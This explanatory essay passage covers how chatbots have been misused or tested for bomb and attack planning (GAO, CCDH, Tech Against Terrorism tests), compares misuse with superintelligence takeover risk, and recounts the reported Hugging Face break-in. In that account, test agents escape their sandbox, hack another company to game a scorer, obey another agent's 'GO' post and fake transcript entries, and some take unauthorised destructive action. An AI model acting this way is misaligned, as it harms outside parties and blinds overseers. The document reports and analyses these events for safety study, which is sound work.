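All the cases so far involve individuals or small cells. An armed group with territory, workshops and experienced bomb-makers can use AI differently, and the main evidence for this comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram or a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, in 57 sessions. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* gives these figures and dates the study to 10 July 2026.

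The former members told Juelich that the groups had used the American chatbots ChatGPT and Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. "We used it a lot," one said in an interview quoted by ADF Magazine. Juelich concludes that the groups had specialised AI units and internal training, and that AI had helped them plan attacks and solve problems with weapons. According to ICCT's summary of the study, the former members also credited AI with making their explosive devices more powerful.

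These are self-reports, and nobody has publicly checked them against chat records or examined weapons made before and after the use of AI. People who have left an armed group may want to be useful to a researcher, exaggerate what they knew, or blame AI for things they did themselves. They may also misremember which ideas came from AI and which from an experienced colleague. Juelich interviewed people about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice inconsistencies, but several members of the same unit could still share a mistaken belief.

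The interviews do have an advantage over police evidence such as chat logs, because former members can describe what their group did with the AI's answers. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports a former commander's claim that the group learned a difficult manoeuvre with AI's help. Eighteen fighters died practising it and eight completed it. If the account is true, AI helped the group do something it might not otherwise have attempted, but few groups would accept so many deaths.

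Boko Haram was carrying out bombings more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, so it did not first learn to make bombs from AI. AI could plausibly improve the weapons and tactics the group already had, and that could still kill many people. Under the expected-harm formula, a small increase in harm per successful attack matters more for a group that attacks regularly than for an individual who attacks once.

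ICCT overstates the evidence when it writes that the study demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails" in chatbots. Former members can testify that they got answers they wanted, but they can't establish that every safeguard failed, since they may have forgotten the refusals and the products have changed since they left. Juelich herself describes the group's use of AI as conventional. Some interviewees said the group had previously considered weapons capable of mass casualties, and she treats this as a warning about what terrorists might want from AI in future.

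### Weapons work in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes six cases in its section on conventional weapons, which it defines to include bombs. None of the six concerns a homemade bomb or an individual planning to attack the public. They mainly concern military engineering, intelligence and procurement.

| Where the users were | What they used Claude for | How far the work got |
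|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test firing, which apparently failed |
| China | A specification and a proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the control software |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations and tests on circuit boards |
| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions of a working program |
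| Russia | Buying restricted goods for probable government and defence customers | Requests to suppliers, tender documents and shipping correspondence |
| China | Research on foreign energy weapons and their suppliers | Briefings and reports for senior officials |

Some of the users did not work for a state. Anthropic thinks the Russian drone developers were a small team of freelancers, although they claimed to have government funding. It describes the users in Yemen as a cell working on three weapons programmes. The cell's members ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review.

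A lone bomber might seek advice from an AI, but these users mainly gained labour. They already had expertise and access to hardware, and Claude did work that would otherwise have required more programmers. An AI agent can also write and test guidance software on a computer, so the physical limits that apply to a homemade bomb matter less for much of the work, though they still apply when someone has to launch the rocket. The users in Yemen came back within hours of their test to work out what had gone wrong, and Anthropic inferred from this that the test had failed. It found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service.

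Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni cell's requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude. The company has since introduced new classifiers for requests about weapons development and high-yield explosives. This shows that it takes the risk from explosives seriously, but not how many would-be bombers have used Claude.

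As with the cyber cases, the only public account comes from Anthropic. It chose these six cases because they were notable, so the absence of a homemade bomb among them doesn't show that nobody asked Claude for help making one. A person who asked two questions about explosives, was refused and left would be unlikely to be included, even if they were dangerous.

### Why counting cases can't measure uplift

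The number of known plots involving AI could rise even if chatbots gave attackers no help. Many people now use AI for shopping, travel and homework, and plotters do too. A hypothetical country has 100 violent plotters every year. If the share who use chatbots rises from 5% to 60% over a few years, the number of plots involving AI grows from five to 60 a year, even though the number of plotters and their success rate stay the same.

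Terrorists have often adopted ordinary consumer technology. In an analysis of Islamic State's use of AI, Broekaret and Clarke describe the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to choose technologies that are cheap, easy to use and hide, and available in shops. Chatbots fit this description well, and so do smart glasses. The man who attacked New Orleans on 1 January 2025, the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, had used smart glasses to study his target. He found them convenient but may not have needed them.

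Investigators are also more likely to notice help from AI than help from other sources, because a hosted chatbot can leave a dated, word-for-word record of what a plotter asked, while someone who learned the same thing from a library book or an old friend may leave no record. Lawyers and police increasingly use chat records as evidence in American courts, as IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) describes, and conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer.

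Because chat records can help police discover plots, AI may be involved in a larger share of known plots than of all plots. Suppose that 40 people are each planning an attack, and half of them use a hosted chatbot. The police discover 15 of the 20 who use one, partly through their chat records, and only five of the 20 who don't. Three quarters of the known plots then involve AI, although the true share is half.

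The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A plotter who uses an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with a company, and one who gets good advice on avoiding attention may never be noticed. The most successful users of AI could therefore be missing from the count. So could people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help them or persuaded them to talk to someone. Missing the first group would make AI look less dangerous than it is, and missing the second would make its safeguards look less effective than they are.

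Criminal trials don't correct for any of this, because a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did and intended, not that the defendant needed AI to do it. That also limits what a sceptic can infer from the lack of a proven case in which the attacker needed AI, since such a case could already have gone through the courts without anyone asking about it.

Researchers could learn more by comparing plotters who used AI with similar plotters who didn't. They would need to know how long each one prepared, whether they gave up, and whether their device worked. They could also check chat logs to see whether a suspect received an answer, misunderstood it, or changed a plan because of it. Publishing the logs in full would spread dangerous advice, so police and AI companies would have to let a few trusted researchers study them in confidence.

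## Will chatbots help someone plan a bombing, and does that help matter?

Leading AI chatbots will sometimes help a person plan a bombing, even though their developers train them to refuse. Tests by a US government agency and two non-profit groups showed this between late 2025 and autumn 2026. None of the tests measured whether people planning an attack would get further with a chatbot than with a search engine, so they don't show how much the help matters.

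### The US government's covert test

GAO, which normally reviews the work of federal agencies, tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies that run them. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked for a report on how people could misuse such products. GAO released the results on 18 November.

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios to test, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), randomly assigned two to each scenario, and ran one test per platform. GAO labels the platforms A to D in its published results, so readers can't tell which platform gave which answers.

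All four platforms produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Safeguards activated in every test, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators still got a plan each time. GAO did not publish its prompts or the technical instructions.

GAO then checked whether the plans would work. It agreed with experts on which parts it could verify safely, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. The people it consulted included a fire department's bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO judged all four plans feasible based on these checks, but nobody carried the plans out. The ABC News article's opening implies that all four platforms planned bombings, but GAO gave only two of them that scenario.

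One test per platform shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. Even if the investigators' approach worked only 47% of the time, all four tests would succeed about one time in 20. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators may have been more persistent or skilled than a typical would-be bomber, or less so than a determined one.

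### How the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. They may well have, but only repeating the test would show whether the changes would have stopped the investigators.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can fail, and that it disputed GAO's comparison between models. GAO's design does make comparisons weak, because one platform's plan could be more detailed than another's due to the scenario, the investigators' choices or luck.

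One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. Its representatives said the model had refused about a third of them, steered the user toward something less harmful in another third, and given benign answers to the rest. But Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after." Both accounts could be true, because the thirds are approximate and a few harmful answers among 300 could have been enough.

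A plotter who worked as GAO did on that platform would have met about 200 refusals or redirections, each giving the company a chance to notice the account. Hassan's warning that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours leaves this out. But nothing the companies noticed during GAO's tests stopped the investigators from finishing.

### The test of ten chatbots

GAO's investigators worked around the safeguards. In a simpler test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the news channel CNN posed as users who showed signs of wanting to commit violence, and checked whether the chatbots still helped them.

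The test took place in November and December 2025. It covered ten chatbots and 18 scenarios and produced 720 responses, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. Some of the invented users were minors. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks and assassinations as well as bombings, so the overall percentages are not specific to bombs.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently tried to talk users out of violence, doing so in 76% of its responses.

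Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the results as disturbing but limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the researchers divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72. A sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points, which is small enough to separate the best chatbots from the worst but too large for a detailed ranking.

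The scoring also measures a chatbot's judgement more than the value of its help. In one example, ChatGPT provided maps of a high school campus to users who had shown an interest in school violence. Such maps may be easy to find elsewhere, but ChatGPT should not have given them to those users. A chatbot that misses such obvious warning signs might also miss them when the information is harder to find.

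Meta replied that it had taken steps to fix the problems, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, said its site carries disclaimers that the conversations are fictional (IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*).

### Tech Against Terrorism's tests

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, has run the broadest tests. It paid for the first one itself and published the results in July 2026 as *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each response was to a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

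The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then gave the content anyway, so simply counting refusals could make a model look safer than it is. About a third of all responses gave what the researchers called "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds.

Two of the 27 were open-weight models with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They raised the average only slightly. Assuming each model gave the same number of responses, the uplift share for the other 25 would still be about 28% even if every answer in which these two complied counted as uplift.

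Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, far more than in several other categories. But the 2,500 responses were spread over 27 models and 26 kinds of misuse, so they averaged only three or four per model for each kind. That is too few to show how reliably any particular model refuses questions about bombs. Compliance across the models also ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the wording of requests with the same technical content.

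In October the group reported on more than 130 models, three in five of which failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This is a strict standard. A hypothetical model with a 1 in 200 chance of giving such an answer to each question on these subjects would fail 78% of the time if it were asked 300 such questions.

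A strict standard makes sense for a safeguard, because an attacker can also ask many questions. But a 60% failure rate doesn't mean that 60% of chatbot conversations about terrorism produce a usable plan. The rate also doesn't describe the chatbots most people use, because the sample included altered models, all of which failed. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that the researchers found no evidence that extremist organisations were using altered models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Meta, whose Llama model was tested in both original and altered form, replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms prohibit illegal use.

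### Harmful answers and measured uplift

These tests measured what chatbots wrote, but uplift depends on what people can then do. In an invented example, 100 people try to straighten a bent bicycle wheel using only a search engine, and 40 succeed. Another 100 also have a chatbot, and 44 succeed. Even if the chatbot's instructions are correct 95% of the time when tested alone, its uplift is only four more successes per 100 people, because most of those who failed knew what to do but couldn't do it.

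The table shows how the tests differ from a trial that measures uplift, such as the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a biology laboratory.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers scored | Comparison without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 4 platforms, one test each | Whether the plan was feasible | None |
| CCDH and CNN | 10 chatbots, 720 responses | Whether the chatbot helped an apparently violent user | None |
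| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 models, nearly 2,500 responses | Whether the model complied, and how useful the answer was | Automated web searches |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Whether people completed laboratory tasks | People with internet access only |

GAO acknowledged that the information in its plans "wasn't new" and saw the danger in how fast the platforms assembled it. But its tests had no comparison group doing the same work with only a search engine. The 12-hour figure comes from those tests, while the "weeks or months" without AI is an estimate.

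Saving time could help an impulsive attacker more than one who has already spent months preparing. An angry person who would lose interest after a week of reading might act on a plan that was ready the same evening. Faster planning also gives friends and the police less time to notice.

An attacker would also struggle to check whether a plan is feasible. Experts told GAO that its plans were, but an attacker can't safely consult an expert such as a bomb squad commander.

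In its July test, Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for what people can find online. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person might find in a similar time, so that graders could compare it with the model's answer. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available. Nine gave answers, some about explosives, that the graders considered accurate and detailed enough to act on.

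This comparison is better evidence than a count of refusals, and it weakens the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find. But it compares two pieces of text, and a better text may not help someone who lacks the materials or the manual skill. Software may also search less thoroughly than a determined person. The article reports the group's own test, so it doesn't independently confirm the results.

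*Guardrails Under Test* also argues that critics are wrong to look for one decisive answer that turns a harmless person into a bomber. Over a long conversation, a chatbot might correct a misunderstanding, remove a doubt and make the user feel that someone takes the project seriously. Together these effects could be large even if each is small. This is plausible, and allegations from real cases suggest that encouragement deserves study. But a test of single questions can't show that this happens, and small discouragements might add up in the same way.

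Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a floor because it asked only single questions in English, and concludes that "the real-world risk is higher". More persistent questioning would probably produce more harmful answers, so the results may well understate what models will write. But they don't establish a minimum for how much the answers help an attacker, which could be close to zero if most people can't use them.

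An AI company can treat a bomb plan from its chatbot as a safeguard failure without measuring uplift, because hardly any legitimate user needs such a plan. But a government needs some idea of uplift to decide how to divide its effort between chatbots and other measures, such as controls on explosives precursors. If plotters can find the same instructions elsewhere within a day, making chatbots better at refusing will prevent few bombings.

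### What an uplift trial involves

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much more work it takes to measure uplift. They registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more favorable one afterwards. They randomly chose who could use chatbots, and blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for everyone else. Everyone received the same four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

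The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but they even had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with chatbots. Hong and colleagues had expected far more, about 40% of the chatbot group and 19% of the internet group. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

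Other measures suggest that the chatbots helped somewhat. In one of the tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The chatbot group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. More of the chatbot group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

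Between the second and eighth weeks, the chatbot users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The tests of harmful answers largely measure how good a chatbot's answers look, so someone who relies only on them might overestimate how much it helps, as the second group did.

### Why the result doesn't settle the question for bombs

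The biology trial can't show that chatbots are harmless to would-be bombers. Its low success rates reflect its particular tasks, which required weeks of careful work with living cells. Results varied widely even within the trial. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, but more than half the internet group managed it. Since experts can misjudge the difficulty of tasks they chose themselves, we can't assume that a result for viruses also holds for explosives.

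The trial also removed some obstacles that a bomber would face and added others. Participants had a laboratory and materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain them. They could repeat a failed step as often as they liked, whereas a mistake with explosives may kill the bomber. They could work only during the sessions, a limit that a committed attacker wouldn't have. These differences don't all bias the trial's estimate in the same direction, so there is no simple way to adjust it.

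The models are also out of date. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. People now have more practice with chatbots, too. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Chatbots probably help novices more now than they did then, but strong test scores don't show how much more, since mid-2025 models also did well on biology tests.

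Safeguards could make the effect smaller outside the trial. The trial's models had no safety classifiers, while a would-be bomber using an ordinary chatbot would run into refusals and might lose their account. The trial is therefore closer to a measure of the models' capabilities than of the help a company's product would give.

### Why nobody can run the same trial with explosives

In a direct copy of the trial, novices would have to make explosives without expert guidance. No ethics committee could reasonably approve this. Adults can consent to some risks to themselves, but not on behalf of neighbours or rescue workers. Participants who succeeded, including those in the group without AI, would also leave with a dangerous skill.

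Expert supervision wouldn't solve the problem. Stopping each dangerous mistake would keep people safer, but it would also teach them something and change the result. If the expert didn't step in, someone might die. Hong and colleagues could let people fail because their tasks used harmless stand-ins for a dangerous virus, and a failed experiment usually wasted only time and supplies.

The law is another obstacle. Many countries require a licence to make explosives, and researchers aren't automatically exempt. Even a study in which nobody makes explosives needs legal advice. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse, but a court may have to decide whether a particular project qualifies. Publishing is also risky, because a detailed report of success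 would show attackers which tools and methods had worked. The biology researchers asked an advisory board of security and virology experts to assess that danger before they published.

Researchers could still measure parts of the process by giving novices a difficult but harmless and legal chemistry task, with or without a chatbot, and comparing how many in each group complete it safely. This would test whether AI helps people with practical chemistry, but not whether it helps them obtain restricted materials or overcome their fear of an explosion.

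They could also extend GAO's test by adding people who have only a search engine. Both groups would have the same number of hours, and experts would grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. If 30% of the search-only group and 60% of the chatbot group produced a feasible plan, a study would need roughly 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would produce dozens of dangerous documents, so the researchers would need vetted participants, secure computers and an agreement to destroy the plans after grading.

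## How do these harms differ from superintelligence scenarios?

A would-be bomber who consults a chatbot already wants to hurt people, whereas in most superintelligence scenarios nobody involved wants the harm. A company builds a system that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend and outwits the people who try to stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that almost any goal could lead such a system to seek power, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for most purposes and a system that plans well enough would tend to acquire them. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's ability to shape its future.

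### The two dangers side by side

| | Misuse of capable AI | Superintelligence scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal | A criminal's, a terrorist's or a government's | The AI system's, against its makers' wishes |
| Capability needed | Skills that some group of people already has | Enough to overcome all human resistance |
| Possible harm | Deaths, theft and disruption, and far worse if the weapon is biological | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |
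| Police and deterrence | Work on most attackers | Work only on the people who build the system |
| Recovery and learning | Usually possible | Perhaps impossible |
| Evidence | Real cases, tests and a few trials | Theory and the behaviour of weaker systems |

A thief who steals from a bicycle shop's website has to get past one shop's defences once. A superintelligence trying to take over would have to keep defeating opponents, first the engineers who could switch it off and then governments and armies. The models that broke through AISI's Zero Energy network have some of the abilities this would take, but hacking skill alone isn't enough to persuade officials, run factories or hide a plan for years. The gap could be smaller than it looks if many copies of a weaker system worked together, or if people had already given AI systems control of companies and weapons.

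Police can stop human attackers because they need money and sometimes accomplices, they leave traces, and most of them want to avoid prison. Deterrence fails with hackers whose government protects them and with bombers who intend to die, though police may still find a bomber before the attack. Nobody can arrest an AI system, and threatening to shut it down might lead it to hide what it was doing. Governments can enforce laws against the company that builds the system, but this helps only if they do so before the company loses control of it.

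Societies have so far recovered from every cyberattack and every campaign of conventional bombing. After a cyberattack, victims restore their systems from backups and software makers fix the flaw. After a bombing, investigators trace the materials, and governments can tighten the rules on selling them. People made aviation and many other technologies safer by learning from disasters in this way, though the victims suffer greatly. Such learning requires survivors who are free to act on it, and a superintelligence that had taken control might leave none. An engineered pandemic started by a person could be almost as hard to recover from, so the chance of recovery depends on the weapon as well as on whose goal it serves.

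Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no cases to study, and estimates of how likely one is to cause a disaster rest mostly on judgement. The danger could still be large, because humanity might not recover from the first disaster.

### Why obedience solves one problem and can worsen the other

An AI system that obeyed its user perfectly would never take over on its own initiative and would stop when told to, but it would also help a thief rob a shop. Human accomplices get frightened, have second thoughts or talk to the police, and a perfectly obedient system would do none of these things. Training agents to follow long instructions better therefore makes them less likely to deviate from what their users want, but also more useful to criminals.

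A model that refuses to help a thief must put something above its user's wishes. If it relies on its own judgement of what is harmful, that judgement might one day lead it to resist its developers when they try to correct or retrain it. People who worry about superintelligence fear this kind of resistance because a powerful system could be confident and wrong.

A developer can instead train the model to put the company's rules above the user's instructions. The model then refuses the thief because it obeys the company. This works better, but the danger then comes from anyone who can change the rules, such as a corrupt employee, a government with power over the company, or someone who steals the model's weights and retrains it.

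Much of the conflict disappears if a model is allowed to decline tasks but not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being switched off. Declining can prevent harm without the model taking control of anything, just as a locksmith can prevent a burglary by refusing to open a stranger's door. It is hard to get a model to keep to this distinction under pressure, over days of work and alongside other agents that ignore it.

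### Which danger matters more?

*Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that even the most damaging cyberattacks wouldn't come close to causing extinction, but that they could lead to something that would. For example, a group might break into a laboratory's network for information it needs to make a biological weapon, or an attack might trigger the launch of nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are the organisation's main concern, and it doesn't discuss homemade bombs. By the same reasoning, a conventional bomb is even less likely than a cyberattack to threaten humanity.

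The argument's strength is that it doesn't require any single attack to be catastrophic, but every step in the chain has to succeed. If a group had a one in ten chance of succeeding at each step (stealing the information, making the weapon and using it as planned), its overall chance would be one in 1,000. These figures are invented, and many groups might try, but because the chances multiply, a large number of ordinary break-ins doesn't show that a catastrophe is close. 80,000 Hours also thinks terrorists are less likely than large companies and powerful governments to control an AI that could create new weapons of mass destruction.

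A 2023 survey of AI researchers that the organisation cites gives the concern some support. Of those asked, 73% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The survey didn't separate how likely respondents thought this was from how bad they thought it would be.

Others argue that human malice combined with capable AI could be catastrophic even if the AI has no goals of its own. In Carlsmith's account, a dangerous system combines advanced abilities with planning and an understanding of power. A person can supply the planning and understanding, so a catastrophe might require only the AI's abilities and could come sooner. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, had no aims of its own and still did what its makers wanted. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar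 apply similar reasoning to politics in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. That check would disappear if AI systems did their work.

This is a good reason not to treat obedience as a complete solution, but it has less bearing on the criminals and would-be bombers in the known cases. Stuxnet took the resources of a state, and a coup of this kind would require AI systems that could replace large parts of an army and a civil service. The people best placed to attempt one already lead governments or AI companies. But they are still human, and rivals, courts and their own staff can oppose them while they prepare.

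The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the focus on superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They rely mainly on ordinary defences against misuse, because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. The same persuasive email can be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. An email filter or a software update works whether or not the attacker used AI, and nobody has to predict what the next model will be able to do.

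Narayanan and Kapoor's position is the most practical one for cyberattacks and conventional bombs, because the attacker still has to get into a real network or buy real materials. The best reply is that ordinary defences depend on defenders having time to adapt, and many organisations already take weeks to install urgent fixes. Defence is also much harder against a new disease than against a fraudulent email, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the rare case that matters most even if they are right about most misuse.

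Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think misuse is a smaller danger than superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies can't reliably choose what a superintelligence would aim for, because they grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. It would then matter little whether a good or a bad person built it, because neither could control it. Misuse leaves most people alive to respond, but they think humanity would not get a second chance after building a superintelligence it couldn't control.

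A rough calculation shows the force of this argument. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks and bombings killed 1,000 people a year for a century, or 100,000 in total. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion. Measured by expected deaths, extinction would be the larger danger if its probability over that century were above one in 80,000. Many people who consider extinction unlikely would still give it a higher probability than that.

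Nobody knows the probability of a takeover by a superintelligence. A person who doubts that companies can build such a system, or that it would behave as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, may reasonably put the probability far lower than they do. The size of a danger also doesn't determine where more time or money would do the most good. A rule on chemical sales can prevent a bombing next year, and spending less on enforcing it would do little to prevent a takeover.

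### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a company without any person telling them to. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It gave each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and required the agent to exploit it to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, writes that the models "were told to hack", but nobody told them to break into another company's servers.

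OpenAI brought in two outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate on an improvised message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

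The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the hidden answers. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the automated scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

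OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. The two accounts agree that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get around. This corrects the company's preliminary account, in which the break-in had helped the models cheat.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours joined the attack, even though their written reasoning often acknowledged that it was outside their task and wrong. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent paused after writing that it should not harm real systems. Another agent, which had no authority to instruct it, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent obeyed, treating the message as permission.

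Other agents refused. Some left the message board after noting that the activity was unethical, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The destructive action may sound admirable, but it makes refusal hard to manage because these agents acted on their own judgement inside systems they had no permission to touch.

The agents also tampered with records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely seemed concerned with deceiving people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so a method that fools the scorer could fool them too.

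### How far to trust these findings

The investigation had substantial access but serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, but the researchers say they disclosed in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not question the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

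There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, that model had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The figures for scale are probably sound, since they come from a large collection of messages. The findings on motive depend on what the agents in the incident wrote while working, which is useful evidence but may not fully explain why they acted.

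Hugging Face, the victim, independently confirmed that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its involvement. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

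According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He argues that how the company develops AI is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

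The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number doesn't measure how serious each incident was. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for severe scenarios, and few of these incidents can have resembled those.

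OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals.

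OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted the exact route the agents took, which depended on previously unknown software flaws. But a company can foresee that agents might escape a test of hacking ability without knowing how they would do it. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

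The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report describes an internal security alert on 19 July and, a day later, evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in. Either way, Hugging Face had already cut the agents off on 13 July.

No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta is trying to hold OpenAI responsible much as the law might hold the owner of a chemical plant responsible for a leak. The success of the case won't depend on whether an AI system can have a goal.

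### What the break-in shares with misuse

For Hugging Face's defenders, the incident was an ordinary cyberattack at unusual speed. The agents used the same kinds of skill as the criminals and spies in the 2025 and 2026 cases, and harmed the same kind of victim. Hugging Face had to find the intruder, shut it out and work out what it had taken, regardless of who or what was responsible. OpenAI expects human attackers to build similar groups of agents and aim them at organisations deliberately, so an ability that appeared by accident in July could become a tool for misuse.

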